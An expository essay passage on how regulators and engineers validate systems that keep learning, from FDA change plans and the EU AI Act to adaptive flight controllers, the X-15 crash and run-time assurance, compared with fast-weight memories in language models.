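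A real device shows what validation under a plan can involve. Fibresolve analyzes chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version adds a new network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

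| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

To pass, the new version had to meet the original study's targets and show that it was no more than 10 points worse than the old one on either measure. It did both, although the improvements could be due to chance. The margin is generous enough that, with an interval as wide as the one for patients with the disease, a version that detected about 5 points fewer of them could have passed this comparison.

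FDA is also concerned that developers who use the same test data repeatedly will learn what is in it and may start to fit their models to it. It therefore asks them to keep test data separate from development and to explain how they will prevent such fitting when they reuse the data. An auditor of fast weights who tests thousands of weight states on one private set of questions would need similar precautions, especially if the developer sees the results and adjusts the gates.

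All of this assumes a pause between making a change and using it. An operator has that pause when releasing one shared memory in hourly versions, but not when a memory updates at every token of a live conversation.

### Devices that keep learning

FDA's guidance covers devices that keep learning. In the agency's 2025 webinar *Final Guidance*, FDA's Nicholas Petrick confirmed that manufacturers may propose plans in which software changes the model automatically, and urged them to discuss such plans with the agency first. But FDA does not appear to have authorized a device that learns continuously in use. When the agency finalized the guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues still described marketed devices as generally locked.

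Even ordinary plans are rare. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans, usually abbreviated as PCCPs, for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). They could not say what was holding manufacturers back.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is a harder case. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that FDA had authorized any device that uses it. *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that FDA asked for public comment in August on how to regulate such devices. Goryachev also reports that FDA considers change plans a poor fit because they assume that a model's behavior is fixed when FDA clears it.

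China's medical regulator doesn't allow algorithms to keep learning while in use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), manufacturers must lock the algorithm so that identical inputs produce identical results. Whether a model with fast weights would meet that requirement depends on what counts as the input. If the memory resets for each patient and the input is everything the model has processed since the last reset, identical inputs produce identical results, apart from small differences in the computer's arithmetic. If the input is only the latest question, the same question may produce different results.

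Regulators can't rely on injury reports to catch what validation misses. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices in the FDA's database of adverse events. A gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event, so nobody reports it there.

### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

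The exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", so the provider has to determine both beforehand. This sounds close to approving an update rule, but an update rule and a state bound would cover only the changes, not the performance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that it is unclear how much detail a provider must give. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU law yet sets up a procedure equivalent to the FDA's plans.

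Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. TTT-E2E has such a loop because it trains on the text it generates. Limiting the size of its memory would not remove the loop, because a biased answer can feed back into a memory of any size.

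Under the Act as passed in 2024, these provisions were to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On either timetable, makers of medical devices did not yet have to comply in December 2026.

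### A controller that adjusts its own gain

An aircraft's controller measures how the aircraft is moving, multiplies the measurement by a number called the gain, and uses the result to set the control surfaces and correct the motion. A gain that suits thin air can be far too high in dense air, so most aircraft use a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes. An adaptive controller instead adjusts the gain during flight, following a fixed law.

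Let x be the rate at which an aircraft rolls, and suppose it obeys

x′ = ax + u

where x′ is the rate of change of x, u is the controller's command, and a is a number that the designer doesn't know. The designer also defines an ideal aircraft, called the reference model, whose roll rate x_m obeys x_m′ = −m x_m + r. Here r is the pilot's command, and m, a positive number, sets how quickly the ideal aircraft settles. The controller applies u = r − Kx. If the gain K equals a + m, the real aircraft behaves exactly like the ideal one. Because a is unknown, the controller has to find this gain by following the law

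K′ = γ e x, with e = x − x_m

The error e is the difference between the actual and ideal roll rates, and γ is a learning rate. If the aircraft rolls faster than it should, K rises and damps the roll more strongly.

The proof that this works uses the quantity V = e² + (K − K*)²/γ, where K* is the right gain. With the equations above, V changes at the rate −2me², which is never positive, so the error and the gain both stay bounded. The proof doesn't require the controller to have the value of K*.

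But the proof assumes that the aircraft follows its equation exactly and that the sensor is perfect. Suppose the pilot gives no command, so the ideal roll rate is zero and e equals x. The law becomes K′ = γx², which can only increase the gain. If the sensor adds root-mean-square noise of 0.1 and γ is 1, the gain rises by about 0.01 per second, or 36 per hour, even though the aircraft hasn't changed.

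### Dead zone, leakage and projection

Engineers have three standard remedies for this drift. A dead zone stops the updates when the error is small:

K′ = γ e x if |e| > e₀, and K′ = 0 otherwise

If e₀ is larger than the noise, noise alone can't move the gain. The designer has to know how large the noise can be, and the controller never corrects errors smaller than e₀.

Leakage pulls the gain steadily toward zero:

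K′ = γ e x − σK

If the product of e and x never exceeds c in size, a gain that starts within γc/σ of zero stays there. But the controller can also lose a good gain. Suppose a is 1 and m is 2, so the right gain is 3 and the aircraft is unstable below 1. With σ at 0.01 per second, in smooth air with no error to correct, the gain falls from 3 to 1 in 110 seconds. After that, any small disturbance grows until the error is large enough to push the gain back up, which engineers call bursting.

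Projection sets hard limits on the gain:

K′ = γ e x, but K′ = 0 if K is at K_min or K_max and the update would take it outside

The proof still holds with limits on the gain K, as long as the right gain, K*, lies between them, because the controller then blocks only updates that would have moved K further from K*. The designer therefore has to know a range that contains K*.

In single numbers and without momentum, the memory rule in Titans has nearly the same form as the law with leakage:

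K_t = (1 − σ)K_{t−1} + γ e x

M_t = (1 − α)M_{t−1} − 2θ(Mk − v)k

Both rules add an error times an input and subtract a fraction of the old value. (The signs differ because K enters the controller's command with a minus sign.) Decay therefore corresponds to leakage, and the limit γc/σ has the same form as the limit for a memory with clipped gradients. Leakage is usually constant, but the decay gate can fall to zero unless the designer sets a minimum. Projection corresponds to moving the weights back into a certified region after each write.

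Titans has no dead zone. Its learning-rate gate can't serve as one because the model computes the gate from the token alone, while the error also depends on what the memory holds.

The similarity does not extend to what the proofs are about. The controller's proof measures progress toward K*, a gain that stays correct as long as the aircraft doesn't change. A memory has no fixed target, because each token brings a new key and a new value. The controller's error also matters directly to passengers, because it is the difference between how the aircraft moves and how it should move, and instruments can measure it. The memory's error measures only whether it returned a certain vector, so it can be zero while the model gives dangerous advice. Finally, a designer can write equations for how an aircraft responds to its controls and test them in a wind tunnel, but nobody has comparable equations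 for how a language model's answers affect what its users type next.

### When the assumptions failed

In 1985 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that a stability proof for an adaptive law can fail to hold for a system only slightly different from the one it assumes. Proofs at the time assumed a simple system, for instance one that settles smoothly after each command. Rohrs and colleagues kept the law but added a second, much faster response to the system, such as a motor or a flexible part might contribute. This made almost no difference for slow signals, but the loop became unstable whenever the feedback gain exceeded about 17, whereas the simple system would have been stable at any higher gain.

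Rohrs and colleagues found two ways to push the gain past that point. One was a command that oscillated about 2.6 times a second. At that frequency the additional delay reverses the system's response, so the corrections push the wrong way and the law keeps raising the gain. The other was a small, persistent disturbance in the measured output, either constant or oscillating at any frequency. This makes the gain creep upward, and the output can look normal until the loop becomes unstable. They concluded that engineers could not use these laws with confidence on real systems, which always have some dynamics missing from the model.

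The paper caused a long argument, partly because practical controllers already had safeguards that the textbook laws lacked. An obvious remedy is projection, which keeps the gain within a set limit, such as a maximum of 10. That limit alone doesn't prove the loop is stable, because a gain that keeps changing can destabilize a loop that would be stable at each fixed value. Eigenvalue checks on memory rules have the same weakness. In 2013 Heather Hussain, Anuradha Annaswamy and colleagues proved that projection keeps a simple adaptive system bounded when its model omits dynamics of a certain class. Designers still have to show that the dynamics missing from their own model belong to that class.

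The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened earlier, on November 15, 1967. The X-15 was an American rocket plane, and the third one built had a Honeywell controller called the MH-96, which kept its gain as high as possible by raising it until the control surfaces began to oscillate and then lowering it. During the climb, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about 230,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, got out of the spin, but the plane went into a dive and began to pitch violently up and down. The gain should have come down as the air became denser, but it stayed high. The plane broke apart and Adams died.

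The investigators blamed the controller, but also a misread instrument, distraction and possibly vertigo. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the plane with two controllers. After a severe fault, it lost control under the MH-96 but kept flying under a modern adaptive controller whose law came from a stability proof. The result is encouraging for designing controllers from such proofs, but it depends on how well the simulation represents the X-15.

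The MH-96 had no such proof. Its designers relied on engineering judgment and flight experience, and the plane had flown 64 times before the accident. By the approximation for clean samples, 64 flights without a fatal loss of control are compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per cent per flight.

### Certifying adaptive controllers

Stephen Jacklin of NASA wrote in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008) that truly adaptive controllers had not reached commercial aircraft because nobody had settled how to certify them. He thought certification would require better ways to show that the learning is stable and converges fast enough, and software that monitors the controller's health in flight.

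*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a NASA-commissioned study by Siddhartha Bhattacharyya, Darren Cofer and colleagues, identified a more basic obstacle, which is that civil certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behavior before it operates. A fixed adaptive law meets part of this requirement, since engineers can verify that the software carries out the law correctly, but they can't list in advance every gain the law will produce or how the aircraft will fly with each one.

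Regulators have since started with the easier case, models that finish learning before use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only these models. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year treats AI that keeps learning in operation as a separate problem from AI that has already learned.

Engineers can also put an unproven adaptive controller inside a simpler system that they can verify, an approach called run-time assurance. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state throughout the flight and switches to a simple backup controller if the aircraft comes too close to a safety limit. The engineers have to prove that the monitor reacts in time and that the backup can recover from any state in which it might take over, but they don't have to prove anything about the adaptive controller. This works because a few measurements, such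 as speed, altitude and attitude, show when an aircraft is approaching danger, and because a backup controller can fly it to safety.
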